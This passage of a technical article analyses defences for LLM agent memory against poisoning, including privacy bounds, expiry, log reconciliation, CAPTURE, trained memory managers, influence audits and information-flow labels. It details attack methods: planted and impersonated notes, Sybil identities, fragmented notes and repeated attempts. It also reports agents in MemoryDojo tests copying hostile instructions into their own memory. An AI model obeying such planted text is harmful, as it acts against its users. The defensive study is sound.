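The same factor limits the expected value of any quantity that can't be negative, such as money lost. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an outcome that has a 1% chance on honest data, such as choosing a dishonest vendor.

| Poisoned records | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance |
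|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 40 | 55 | 55% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | no useful limit |

An attacker needs at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ records to multiply an outcome's probability by $\tau$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ doubling it takes at least seven. This protection weakens gradually as the attacker adds records, whereas a vote can change suddenly once the attacker exceeds its budget. But the budget again covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the attacker adds one record a day, the bound allows the probability to grow by a factor of 2.7 after ten days and about 22,000 after a hundred.

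Some learners satisfy only a weaker definition of differential privacy, which allows an extra probability $\delta$ for each changed record. These extras also grow as changes accumulate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, an outcome that never happens on honest data could have a 1.4% chance after 50 poisoned records, and after 93 the bound allows any probability.

Ma and colleagues designed attacks on private versions of two standard statistical models to measure how much damage is possible in practice. With 317 artificial examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten examples had little effect, and the attacks became stronger as the number changed rose from 20 to 100. The damage always stayed below the theoretical limit. Either better attacks exist, or the limit is too pessimistic because it depends only on the learner's privacy.

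The noise also hides honest records. Suppose a user tells an agent once that they have moved house. If the agent's whole memory is private at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this message can raise the probability that the agent uses the new address by at most about 11% of its previous value. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to quantities that many people report, such as delivery times, than to facts that one person states once.

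### Deleting old records to renew the budget

Deleting every record after $L$ days, which caps the number of hostile records in memory, also turns a lifetime budget into a budget per window. If the attacker adds at most $r$ records a day, a defence that can withstand $B$ hostile records keeps working for as long as

$$rL \le B$$

With one hostile record a day and a budget of 11 hostile records, the agent can keep records for 11 days, or for 10 days if the differential-privacy factor must stay at 2.7. These limits hold however long the attack lasts, because one old hostile record expires for each new one that arrives. The system still needs a way to enforce the rate $r$ across all of the attacker's Sybil identities.

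Expiry also has to remove everything the agent derived from a record. A model that continues training from last month's parameters still carries the influence of deleted data. Wang and Feizi avoid this by training each month's classifier only on data from its own window. Notes can also preserve expired content. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents wrote their own copies of hostile instructions, and a copy with a new date would outlast the original. A summary or copy should therefore inherit the date of its oldest source. Sharma's signed memory allows a cruder form of expiry, since replacing the secret key invalidates every earlier record, planted or honest.

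How much useful knowledge expiry destroys depends on the subject. Wang and Feizi compared models trained on the latest month of headlines with models trained on the latest twelve months:

| Category | Accuracy with 1 month | Accuracy with 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 59% | 26% |
| Politics | 62% | 54% |
| Travel | 52% | 62% |
| College | 42% | 57% |
| All categories | 54% | 53% |

Old headlines made predictions worse for world news and politics, where the subjects change quickly, so deleting them would do no harm there. They improved predictions for travel and college by providing more examples.

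An agent's notes about its user may degrade more. If a user mentions a food allergy about once a year, at random times, an 11-day window contains no mention of it 97% of the time. For something mentioned once a month, the figure is still 69%. A 90-day window would almost always contain a monthly fact, but it would also hold 90 records from an attacker who adds one a day. A vote would need about 180 parts, all in agreement on honest data, to withstand those records.

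## Periodic correction against a protected record

Expiry deletes a note about the user's food allergy along with the attacker's notes. An agent could instead keep a permanent record and regularly correct its working memory against that record. If an attacker cannot change the record, it anchors the memory, as the fixed reference of 0.2 anchored the vendor's score.

### A working memory and an append-only log

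*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). The agent rewrites a working memory, which is a graph of linked facts, while the system keeps a separate append-only log of raw observations. A gate compares each proposed update with a small set of protected core facts and rejects any update that contradicts them. Every $N$ steps, the system replays raw entries from the log to correct any drift in the working memory.

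Suppose a user says "I like mild spicy food". After one summary the memory might read "likes spicy food", and after another "loves very spicy food". The agent might then suggest ghost pepper wings. Replaying the log restores the milder preference because the log still holds the original sentence.

The gate catches only claims that contradict the core facts, so a false claim that the user wants invoices forwarded passes if those facts don't mention invoices. The gate can also reject a true update, such as the user's new address after a move, if the old address is a core fact. The SSGM paper acknowledges this problem and leaves it open.

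The paper reports no experiments. It offers three hypotheses for others to test: that drift levels off in agents with these controls but grows roughly linearly in agents without them, that access rules reduce the success of injections from other users, and that contradiction checks slow down writing.

### Drift over 10,000 steps

The paper measures drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and that of the truth. Drift therefore ranges from 0 to 2, and is 1 when the embeddings are at right angles. Suppose each update adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the drift. After $T$ steps without correction, the drift is at most $T\varepsilon$. With a reconciliation every $N$ steps, only the updates since the last one count, so the expected drift is at most

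$$N\varepsilon + r$$

where $r$ is the residual, the error that remains straight after a reconciliation. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $N = 100$.

| Steps | Bound without correction | Bound with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 + $r$ |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 + $r$ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 + $r$ |
| 100,000 | 2 (the maximum) | 0.01 + $r$ |

After 10,000 steps, the uncorrected memory could have nothing in common with the truth, while the corrected one is, apart from $r$, as close to the truth as it was after the first hundred steps. Reconciling every 10 steps would reduce the 0.01 term to 0.001 but would not reduce $r$.

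### What the proof takes for granted

The proof adds up the errors of successive steps, which is valid if $\varepsilon$ limits how much each update can increase the drift from the truth. If $\varepsilon$ instead limits the difference between one version of the memory and the next, which is easier to measure, the proof fails because the total change in cosine similarity can exceed the sum of the changes at each step. For example, if 100 updates each differ from the previous version by 0.0001 and all turn the embedding in the same direction, the total drift is about 0.84 instead of 0.01. The total angle can't exceed the sum of the angles at each step, so a designer could repair the proof by limiting the angle of each step.

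The proof also requires $\varepsilon$ to be small. That assumption fits gradual distortion, but a single planted record can determine an answer, and SSGM does not limit the effect of a single update that passes the gate.

Most of the result depends on the assumption that $r$ stays constant however long the agent runs. Experiments in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) make this plausible if summarising is the only source of errors. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without any memory. When it updated a memory of lessons after each puzzle, even with the correct solutions available, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 53% by the tenth round. When it built the memory from all the solutions in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. No attacker was involved, so repeated rewriting caused the damage, and going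 back to the raw material avoided it.

How the system replays the log matters too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed what the model could see and do at each update:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70% |
| Keep the raw records | 77% |

Old notes influenced new ones, even when the model could not edit the old ones. SSGM's reconciliation takes both the current memory and the log as inputs, so old errors could remain afterward and $r$ could grow. Rebuilding the memory from the log alone would avoid this.

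Anthropic's Dreams, a feature in research preview, resembles reconciliation. It reads an existing memory and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new memory in which the latest value replaces contradicted entries. The old memory stays intact, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. But if a transcript contains an attacker's text, the latest value may come from the attacker.

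### A faithful log of false statements

An attacker can get a false claim into the log without tampering with it by emailing the agent, because the log accurately records the email. If the email says the user wants invoices forwarded, and the agent accepted this the first time, it may well accept it again on replay. Reconciliation corrects errors the agent made in summarising its evidence, but it doesn't remove planted evidence.

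Suppose an agent estimates delivery times by averaging its log. The honest entries are all 10 days, but a tenth of the log comes from an attacker, whose entries are all 30 days. Every reconciliation then returns the estimate to 12 days, so $r$ is two days whatever $N$ is, and it grows with the attacker's share of the log. Taking the median instead would keep the estimate at 10 days until the attacker supplied half the entries, but that limit on $r$ would come from the median and the attacker's share, not from reconciliation.

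*Agent Flight Recorder (2026)* describes a log whose cryptographic fingerprints the system regularly publishes on a blockchain, so that auditors can detect changes to old entries. If somebody takes over the agent's computer, the log still protects the earlier history but cannot guarantee that new entries are true.

The bound holds against an attacker only if the anchor excludes everything the attacker could have written or influenced, and everything the agent derived from that material. The log can keep such entries for investigators, as long as the replay doesn't use them as evidence.

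Correction can easily miss entries derived from a bad record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative (2026)* studied agents whose memory held both a revoked policy and its replacement. Filtering out revoked records stopped all the unsafe actions in a test where agents could not write to memory. But an agent that can write may act on the revoked policy and then store its decision as a current record, which the filter lets through. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions (2026)* proposes selective replay for such cases. This method traces which steps depended on a faulty memory, reruns them in their original order, and withholds the invalid claims until it has replacements.

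Selective repair works only after somebody notices the harm, and it gets harder as planted records accumulate and reinforce one another, as *MemAudit (2026)* points out. It also damages good memories. In tests for *MemSecBench (2026)*, agents removed the planted content in 86% of successfully poisoned cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire (2026)* found that records of origin and rollback to an earlier state worked best for recovery. But no automatic method could remove a false instruction embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source without also destroying the genuine part.

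Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo the actions the agent took based on it. The survey *Always-On Agents (2026)* warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made, unless the system keeps a separate record of irreversible actions. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

### Correcting a little at every step

An agent could also correct its memory slightly with each update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, analyse agents that write lessons from their own experience into a shared memory. Let $V_t$ be the gap between the agents' best possible performance and their performance with the current memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each update removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of this gap, and new mistakes add at most $\nu$ to it, on average:

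$$E[V_{t+1}] \le (1-\gamma)\,V_t + \nu$$

Here $\nu$ is an amount of error per update, whereas for the anomaly detector it was the attacker's share of the traffic. Applying the inequality $T$ times gives

$$E[V_T] \le (1-\gamma)^T V_0 + \frac{\nu}{\gamma}\left(1-(1-\gamma)^T\right)$$

so the expected error settles at or below $\nu/\gamma$. Chen and colleagues proved that this ceiling cannot be improved for the whole class of processes that satisfy the assumption. A process that removes exactly $\gamma$ of the error and adds exactly $\nu$ ends up at $\nu/\gamma$, so any lower ceiling would be wrong for that process.

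With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\nu = 0.0001$, the ceiling is 0.01, the same as $N\varepsilon$ in the SSGM example. Removing 1% of the error at every step therefore gives the same bound as removing all of it every 100 steps.

An attacker can raise the ceiling by raising $\nu$. If one update in ten is hostile and adds 0.05, $\nu$ rises by 0.005 and the ceiling by 0.5. The bound also concerns average performance, so an agent that forwards every invoice to a thief but does everything else well might have a very small $V_t$.

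The correction $\gamma$ requires information from outside the text being filtered. An agent could read the same notes in two possible worlds, including a note that a supplier has raised its prices, which is true in only one of them. A filter that reads only the text must treat the note identically in both worlds, so if it helps in one, it does harm in the other. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that for any such filter, there is a pair of worlds with identical text, and in at least one of them the expected error never falls below its starting value. A filter that can check the world, for example by looking up the price list, can reduce the error to zero in both.

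In their experiments, a filter that read only text accepted 34.5% of harmful updates. A filter that tested updates against the environment accepted only 6.2% of harmful updates, and it accepted more helpful updates (85% against 73%). SSGM's gate also reads only text, so it is only as reliable as the process that established the core facts.

### How often to correct

If the log contained only honest entries, frequent reconciliation would take computing time but lose little knowledge, since the replay could recover it. When the anchor excludes untrusted sources, each correction also erases what the agent learned from the honest ones among them. Suppose a supplier's website correctly announces a new office address, and nobody adds it to the anchor. With $N = 100$, the agent forgets the address within 100 steps. For a numerical memory with $\gamma = 0.01$, half of any change missing from the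 anchor disappears after 69 steps.

If each hostile input can move the memory by at most $c$, and harm begins at a displacement of $d$, the interval must satisfy

$$N < \frac{d-r}{c}$$

With $c = 0.01$, $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, that means fewer than 40 steps. If a single record is decisive, no interval longer than one step is safe. An attacker who knows the schedule can also plant the record again right after each reconciliation, so with $N = 100$ it is present for up to 99 of every 100 steps.

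Image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled pictures face a similar trade-off. Even without an attacker, they learn from their own wrong predictions and can collapse, assigning almost every picture to a few categories. *RDumb* (2023) prevents this by restoring the original parameters at fixed intervals, but a full reset also erases the useful things the classifier has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped substantially after each full reset and recovered slowly. It also points out that a fixed schedule can reset too early or too late because it ignores how close the classifier is to collapse.

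Their own method improved on the best earlier one by 44% on the hardest level of one benchmark. It resets only when predictions become more concentrated in a few categories than usual, and it restores only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output. Outsiders can set off this trigger, as they can the anomaly detector's false-alarm reset. An attacker who wants to change one particular answer could also avoid triggering a reset, since that change would hardly affect the overall mix of predictions.

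*RDumb++ (2026)* includes a soft reset, which moves the parameters a fixed fraction of the way back to their starting values and so works like $\gamma$. One version with soft resets was stable under gradual change, while one with full resets did better when conditions changed abruptly.

### Who may change the anchor

An anchor that never changes becomes outdated. Chen and colleagues tested agents in a resource-allocation game where the best choice changed halfway through. Agents that kept judging updates against old results took 7.8 rounds to switch, while those that re-evaluated their memory under the new conditions took 2.5. Somebody must therefore be able to update the anchor, and an attacker may try to change it the same way.

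Suppose the system moves the anchor a tenth of the way towards the working memory just before each reconciliation, assuming that whatever has lasted until then is probably true. In the SSGM example, an attacker can move the memory 0.01 away from the anchor in 100 steps, so the anchor moves by 0.001 each time. If these movements add up, the anchor moves by 0.1 after 10,000 steps and by 1 after 100,000. The attack takes ten times as long as it would without correction, but there is still no limit to how far it can move the memory.

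Face recognition had this problem years ago. Phones store a template of the owner's face in protected hardware, but some update it after a successful login to keep up with ageing and new glasses. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed that an attacker could present a series of intermediate faces, each similar enough to be accepted, until the system also accepted the attacker's own face. Some systems ask for a PIN before they update the template, which blocks an attacker who doesn't know it.

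The simplest precaution is to deny agents write access to the anchor. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* warns that text injected into a memory store can later pass for trusted memory. Stores are writable by default, but the guide recommends read-only access for reference material. The system saves every version of each memory, so a developer can restore an earlier one.

A personal assistant needs to learn new facts about its user more often than a developer can add them. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a memory may treat as trusted only what the user typed or an exact value that the user confirmed on a screen showing its source. An attacker therefore cannot make a claim trusted just by repeating it.

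In a shared memory, an item becomes trusted for everyone once enough users have confirmed it, with one vote per identity. If somebody objects, the system suspends the promotion and lets later users of the item decide. The difficulty of changing the anchor then depends on how many Sybil identities an attacker can obtain.

PerMIT also lets a language model do the confirming. If this model sees only text, Chen and colleagues' result applies to it, and it cannot tell a true price rise from an invented one. A human can make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system refers to where a value came from and who authorised it, so a user who copies a false claim from a web forum and types it in makes it trusted.

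## Telling a changed mind from a planted memory

When a new statement contradicts an old note, an assistant has to judge whether the user has changed their mind or somebody has planted a claim. Even a user's own messages can carry a planted claim, but an assistant that always keeps its old notes will keep following preferences the user has given up. *CAPTURE*, published in September 2026, treats this as a statistical problem and derives a minimum error for a common class of rules.

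### One sentence with four possible explanations

Suppose an assistant has noted that a programmer likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, it reads a sentence saying that the programmer now wants short summaries with no code. The programmer may have become a manager, or may want short answers in daily meetings but still want detail in design reviews. The sentence could also be a sarcastic reply to a long answer. Or an attacker may have hidden it in a project's documentation, hoping the assistant will start pasting in unreviewed code.

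To tell a changed mind from a planted memory, many agents check how long ago the old note was last confirmed and whether the new statement is labelled as coming from the user, a document or a tool. Neither check is reliable, because an attacker can wait until the old note is out of date, and a user can announce a real change in a document that the agent later summarises.

### The smallest error that recency and source allow

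The table gives invented figures for how often genuine changes and planted claims show each combination of the two clues. A note is "old" if nothing has confirmed it for a long time.

| What the agent sees | Genuine changes | Planted claims | Planted claims, better attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, old note | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| User's message, recent note | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Document, old note | 20% | 40% | 25% |
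| Document, recent note | 10% | 30% | 15% |

If the agent accepts only the user's own messages, it accepts 30% of the first attacker's claims and rejects 30% of genuine changes, so its two error rates add up to 60%. No rule based only on these clues can have a lower total. If the agent also accepted documents that contradict old notes, it would reject only 10% of genuine changes but accept 70% of the attacker's claims, for a total of 80%.

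To see why in general, let $g(v)$ and $a(v)$ be the shares of genuine changes and planted claims that show the combination $v$, and let $d(v)$ be the probability that the rule accepts a claim with that combination. The rate of accepting false updates, $F$, and the rate of rejecting real ones, $R$, are

$$F = \sum_v a(v)\,d(v), \qquad R = 1 - \sum_v g(v)\,d(v)$$

Adding them gives

$$F + R = 1 - \sum_v \big(g(v)-a(v)\big)\,d(v)$$

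The last sum is largest when the rule accepts every combination that is more common among genuine changes and rejects the rest. This maximum is the total variation distance between the two columns, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the table it is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$.

The attacker chooses the second column, and so chooses the distance. If $\delta$ is the smallest distance it can achieve, then against the best attacker

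$$F + R \ge 1 - \delta$$

The better attacker in the table gets users to copy more of its text into their own messages. This lowers the distance $\delta$ to 0.1, so the error rates of any rule add up to at least 90%. With perfect imitation, $\delta$ is 0, and an agent that accepts 80% of genuine changes also accepts 80% of planted claims.

The researchers used 480 pairs of genuine and planted changes, matched in topic and timing, to estimate the distance for one attacker at 0.335. For any rule that uses only recency and source, the share of planted claims accepted plus the share of genuine changes rejected therefore had to be at least 66%. A filter that accepted only what came from the user was at this limit, accepting 21% of planted claims and rejecting 46% of genuine changes. To accept only 5% of this attacker's claims, such a rule would have to reject at least 61% of genuine changes.

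### What the rest of the history adds

Two statements can come from the same kind of source after the same number of days and still have different histories. One may follow several messages about a new job, while the other is unrelated to anything the user has said. Including the full history can't make the best possible rule worse, because a rule can still use only the source and the number of days.

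Extra information improves the rule if it changes some decisions. In the table, documents that contradict old notes account for 20% of genuine changes and 40% of the first attacker's claims, so the best rule rejects them all. Suppose that documents following messages about a new job make up 18 of those 20 percentage points but only 5 of the 40. The agent can then accept the documents that follow such messages, which raises the distance from 0.40 to 0.53 and lowers the smallest total error from 60% to 47%. If planted claims had outnumbered genuine ones both with and without such messages, knowing about the messages would not have improved the rule.

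In the matched pairs, a classifier that read whole histories averaged 83.5% accuracy across genuine and planted cases. After allowing for chance, the researchers put its true accuracy at 80.7% or more. Its two error rates therefore add up to at most 39%, well below the 66% limit for recency and source alone.

This gain is certain only against a fixed attacker. An attacker who can read the conversation may wait until the user mentions a new job and then plant a claim that fits. The history still does no harm in that case, but it is no longer guaranteed to help.

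### Asking the user

The bound applies to agents that must decide from the information they already have. Asking the user adds information, so it can reduce the error below the bound. If the user's answers are wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the burden of each question is equivalent to adding $\kappa$ to the probability of error, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent's chance of deciding wrongly without asking is greater than $\kappa + \varepsilon$.

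The researchers measured 0.08 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.094 for $\kappa$, which add up to 0.174. Suppose genuine and planted claims are equally common overall. When a document contradicts an old note, the first attacker's claims outnumber genuine changes two to one, so the agent's best guess is wrong a third of the time. That is above 0.174, so the agent should ask. If genuine changes outnumbered planted claims ten to one, the guess would be wrong only 9% of the time, which is below 0.174, and asking would not be worthwhile. These comparisons are rough, because the researchers measured $\kappa$ as lost usefulness and did not show that it is on the same scale as an error rate.

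The argument also assumes that the attacker can't influence the user's answer. In the experiments, the answers were stored responses that reflected a simulated user's true preferences. A real user might approve a claim without reading it, or believe it because they saw it on the same web page the agent read.

### 480 episodes with simulated users

The system built on these ideas, also called CAPTURE, chooses among six responses to a new claim: keep the old note, add a new one, limit the old note to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask. A quarantined claim stays in storage but cannot affect any answer unless further evidence supports it within about 14 days. Of the attacks the system blocked, 58% were quarantined.

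The test used 480 held-out episodes from 96 simulated users, and two small language models wrote the responses. An attack counted as a success only if the planted claim changed a later response. The last column shows results for an attacker who ran the released model on their own computer, tried 32 wordings of each claim and used the one most likely to get through.

| Method | Genuine updates followed | Poisoning success | Success when the attacker adapts |
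|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | not tested |
| Accept only the user's messages | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

Much of the improvement over source filtering came from the training labels, since the simpler model achieved most of it. CAPTURE's advantage over the filter was greatest where the source label was misleading. When users pasted an attacker's text into their own messages, the attack succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE. When instructions were hidden in documents, where the label was accurate, the filter did slightly better, with a 4.8% attack success rate compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE.

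CAPTURE lost its security advantage once the attacker adapted, leaving the two methods about equally secure, since the gap between 24.7% and 22.1% is too small to rule out chance. CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, so 24.7% is the better figure to plan with.

Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the system also wrote 240 attacks. These succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter.

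### Twenty attempts against the same filter

Each of these success rates is for a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 11.5%, twenty attempts give a 91% chance.

| Success per attempt | Attempts for at least an even chance | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
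|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 3 | 99.7% |
| 11.5% | 6 | 91% |
| 5% | 14 | 64% |
| 1% | 69 | 18% |

Halving a small success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs, much as halving the cap on reviews doubled the number of reviews the vendor needed. In both cases the defence only delays the attacker, because the attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

Real attempts are not independent. Some published tests of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions, measure success over several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts, where independence would predict 38%. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0% over the same number of attempts, where independence would predict about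 3%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older model against which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, where independence would predict 99%.

One likely reason is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 23% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is still 11.5%, but twenty attempts on each target would succeed against only about half of them. That is somewhat reassuring for a designer who cares about the average target, but an easy target would still almost certainly fall.

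A limit on failed attempts would help more. If the agent permanently blocked an outside source after its first rejected claim, and each claim had an 11.5% chance of being accepted, a source would plant only $0.115/0.885 = 0.13$ claims on average before the block. But an attacker with 100 Sybil identities would plant 13 on average. The agent also couldn't apply this rule to its own user, because CAPTURE failed to follow about one genuine change in six.

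Attempts can also build on one another. Of the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE before the attacker adapted, 21% repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns. Genuine preferences in the benchmark sometimes changed gradually too, over three to five statements, so the two patterns look alike. The researchers do not claim to solve this case.

### A memory manager trained on changes and attacks

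In October 2026 a second group (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*) trained a memory manager on both genuine changes and attacks. The manager is a small language model that decides what to write to memory and which stored records another model may use for its answer. The group built 400 training episodes by inserting genuine changes, attacks and ordinary remarks, in many combinations, into 41 turns from one existing conversation. They also added search results with false passages.

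The score counts an answer only if it is correct and the manager selected all the evidence it needs, and that evidence is up to date and free of attacks. An agent therefore can't score well by guessing correctly from a poisoned memory. The table gives results for a four-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Before training | Best of three existing methods | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
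| Ordinary questions | 40.6% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| Facts that had changed | 9.0% | 11.2% | 28.5% |
| Questions under attack | 5.0% | 21.3% | 34.0% |

No existing method improved on the untrained manager in all three rows. A-Mem, which keeps every note, scored highest of the three on ordinary questions and changed facts but zero under attack. A-MemGuard, which discards records that look inconsistent, did best under attack but fell to 33.3% on ordinary questions.

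The manager had to be trained on examples of both changed facts and attacks. Without examples of changed facts, its score on them fell to 12.7%. Without examples of attacks, planted text reached the answering model in 93.6% of attacked questions, about the same as before training (92.2%). With the full training set, this figure was still high at 59.6%, and it averaged 50.4% over three training runs. The attack test had only 47 questions, and the attacks did not adapt to the manager.

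Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test, using impersonation. For each of 78 changes, they had the person report the change in one version, and in another they put the same statement into a tool result or someone else's message, worded as if that person had written it. In one such note, "Caroline" announced a move to Lyon. Training raised the share of real changes that the agent followed from 29.5% to 70.5%, but it also raised the share of impersonated changes that reached the answering model from 60.3% to 75.6%.

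The two error rates after training, 75.6% and 29.5%, add up to 105%, compared with 100% for an agent that accepted claims by tossing a coin. The comparison is rough because the first rate counts records the manager selected and the second counts wrong answers. Even so, the manager had mainly learned to accept statements that sounded like a person reporting a change in their own life. A hard rule on source labels could have kept the impersonated notes out, but it would also have blocked any genuine change that arrived the same way.

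### Removing a memory and running the agent again

An agent can test what a note does instead of judging it when it arrives. It answers once with the note and once without it, and compares the results. Unlike the classical influence function, this test removes a whole record and can capture a sudden change in a decision.

*MemAudit* uses the test after something has gone wrong. If $h(S)$ is the harm the agent does when its memory contains the set of notes $S$, the influence of note $i$ is

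$$I_i = h(S) - h(S \setminus \{i\})$$

The auditor scores each retrieved note by rerunning the harmful event without it, then combines this score with a second one that is high for notes that contradict similar notes. With GPT-4o, deleting the notes with the highest combined scores cut the attack's success rate on a question-answering agent from 70% to 0%, whereas it was 74% after deleting the same number of notes at random.

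Rerunning the agent for every note is too slow for everyday use. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, published in November, therefore do the reruns in advance and train a model to predict their results. At each action in a recorded task, the agent has four retrieved memories. A language model rewrites one of them to take out anything that looks harmful while keeping the useful facts, and the agent then continues both with the original memory and with the rewritten one. The researchers record four yes-or-no results:

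- whether the agent's next action changed
- whether a successful attack disappeared
- whether a policy violation disappeared
- whether a failed task now succeeded

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. They then train a seven-billion-parameter model to predict the four results from the information available to the agent before it acts. In use, each retrieved memory's score is the highest of the model's four predictions, and another language model rewrites any memory whose score passes a threshold.

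In nine combinations of attack and benchmark, this reduced the attack's success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%. It also raised the share of tasks completed, in one case from 11.5% to 56%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while rerunning the agent for each memory took roughly 20 times as long. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them at the reduced rates would still have a 48–72% chance of succeeding at least once.

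Finding the harmful memories was harder in a separate detection test, where only 4% of the retrieved memories caused harmful changes. The model found 55% of the harmful memories at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Among 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23, miss 18 and wrongly flag 96.

Influence shows which note mattered, but not whether the note was true. A user's real change of address should strongly affect where the agent sends a parcel, but a planted address would too. MemAudit needs a separate judgment of harm, and DriftGuard relies on a language model to decide what to remove from a memory. If a planted preference looks exactly like a genuine one, the same ambiguity remains.

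### Two copies of the same note

Suppose an attacker plants two identical notes, either of which would make the agent forward an invoice to the wrong address. If the auditor removes only one, the agent still follows the other. Each note therefore has an influence of zero, although together they are the entire cause of the harm.

| Planted notes in memory | Harm if either note is enough | Harm if both are needed |
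|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Influence of each note** | **0** | **1** |

If the attack needs both notes, removing either one stops it, so each gets the highest score. More generally, if an attack needs $m$ interchangeable notes, removing notes one at a time exposes it when the attacker has planted exactly $m$. If the attacker plants one extra, the attack still works after any single note is removed, so every planted note scores zero.

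This can happen without any effort by the attacker. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents that acted on a hostile instruction often wrote their own copy of it into memory. Deleting exact duplicates before an audit would help, but not if the copies use different words.

The same problem affects DriftGuard's training data. When two retrieved memories are each sufficient for an attack, neutralising one changes none of the four results, so the training examples label both as harmless. DriftGuard may still flag them if they resemble a memory that caused harm on its own elsewhere. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories.

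An auditor could test groups of notes as well as single notes. Four retrieved notes form 15 groups, counting single notes, which is few enough to test if the reruns take place in advance. Ten notes form 1,023 groups, and twenty form more than a million. Even removing all the retrieved notes from storage may not be enough, because other planted copies that ranked just below them can be retrieved instead.

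Another approach starts with no notes, adds them back in random order, and credits the note that first makes the agent misbehave. A note's average credit over all orders is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Two identical notes each score 0.5, which avoids the zero scores, but an attacker can dilute the scores by planting more copies, since each of ten copies would score only 0.1.

### Harmless-looking notes that work together

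Attackers can also spread a false idea over several notes that each look harmless. *MemIncept* (ICML 2026) automates this for an attacker who can only send the agent ordinary-looking requests. It searches for a set of requests that together lead the agent to the attacker's goal, and keeps each one close in meaning to the victim's likely questions so that the agent will retrieve it later. These sets worked much better than single-record attacks and about as often as openly malicious instructions. They were also hard for both automatic filters and human reviewers to detect.

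A filter that examines one note at a time is poorly suited to detecting such a set, because there may be nothing wrong with any single note. Removing one note and rerunning the agent would expose the set if every note is necessary, but not if the remaining notes are enough to produce the same effect.

*MemPoison* (2026) handles this in its own audits by removing a whole group of records at once. For an attack made of fragments, the group is all the fragments, and for some other attacks it is every record derived from the attacker's single write. The researchers know which records belong together because they planted them. A defender has to guess, and could start by grouping notes by source. With 30 sources, that takes 30 reruns, and removing a source that planted ten copies would remove all ten at once. But an attacker with two Sybil identities could plant a note from each that is sufficient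 on its own, and removing either source alone would again change nothing.

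## Keeping untrusted memories from authorising actions

An agent that can't tell which of its notes are planted can still limit what an outsider's note can do. It could store a stranger's claim about a supplier's bank account and mention it when somebody asks, but not rely on it to send money. To do this, it must track which notes an outsider could have influenced, even after it rewrites them. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, does this tracking.

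### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The system labels each piece of data by its origin, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before every tool call. If a result has several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it takes the least trusted of their labels:

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n), \qquad \text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

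A summary of nine trusted documents and one email from a stranger is untrusted because the email is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) also describes finer labels that list everyone who could have written the data. If Ann and Bob can edit one document, and Bob and Carol another, text that combines the two gets the label {Ann, Bob, Carol}.

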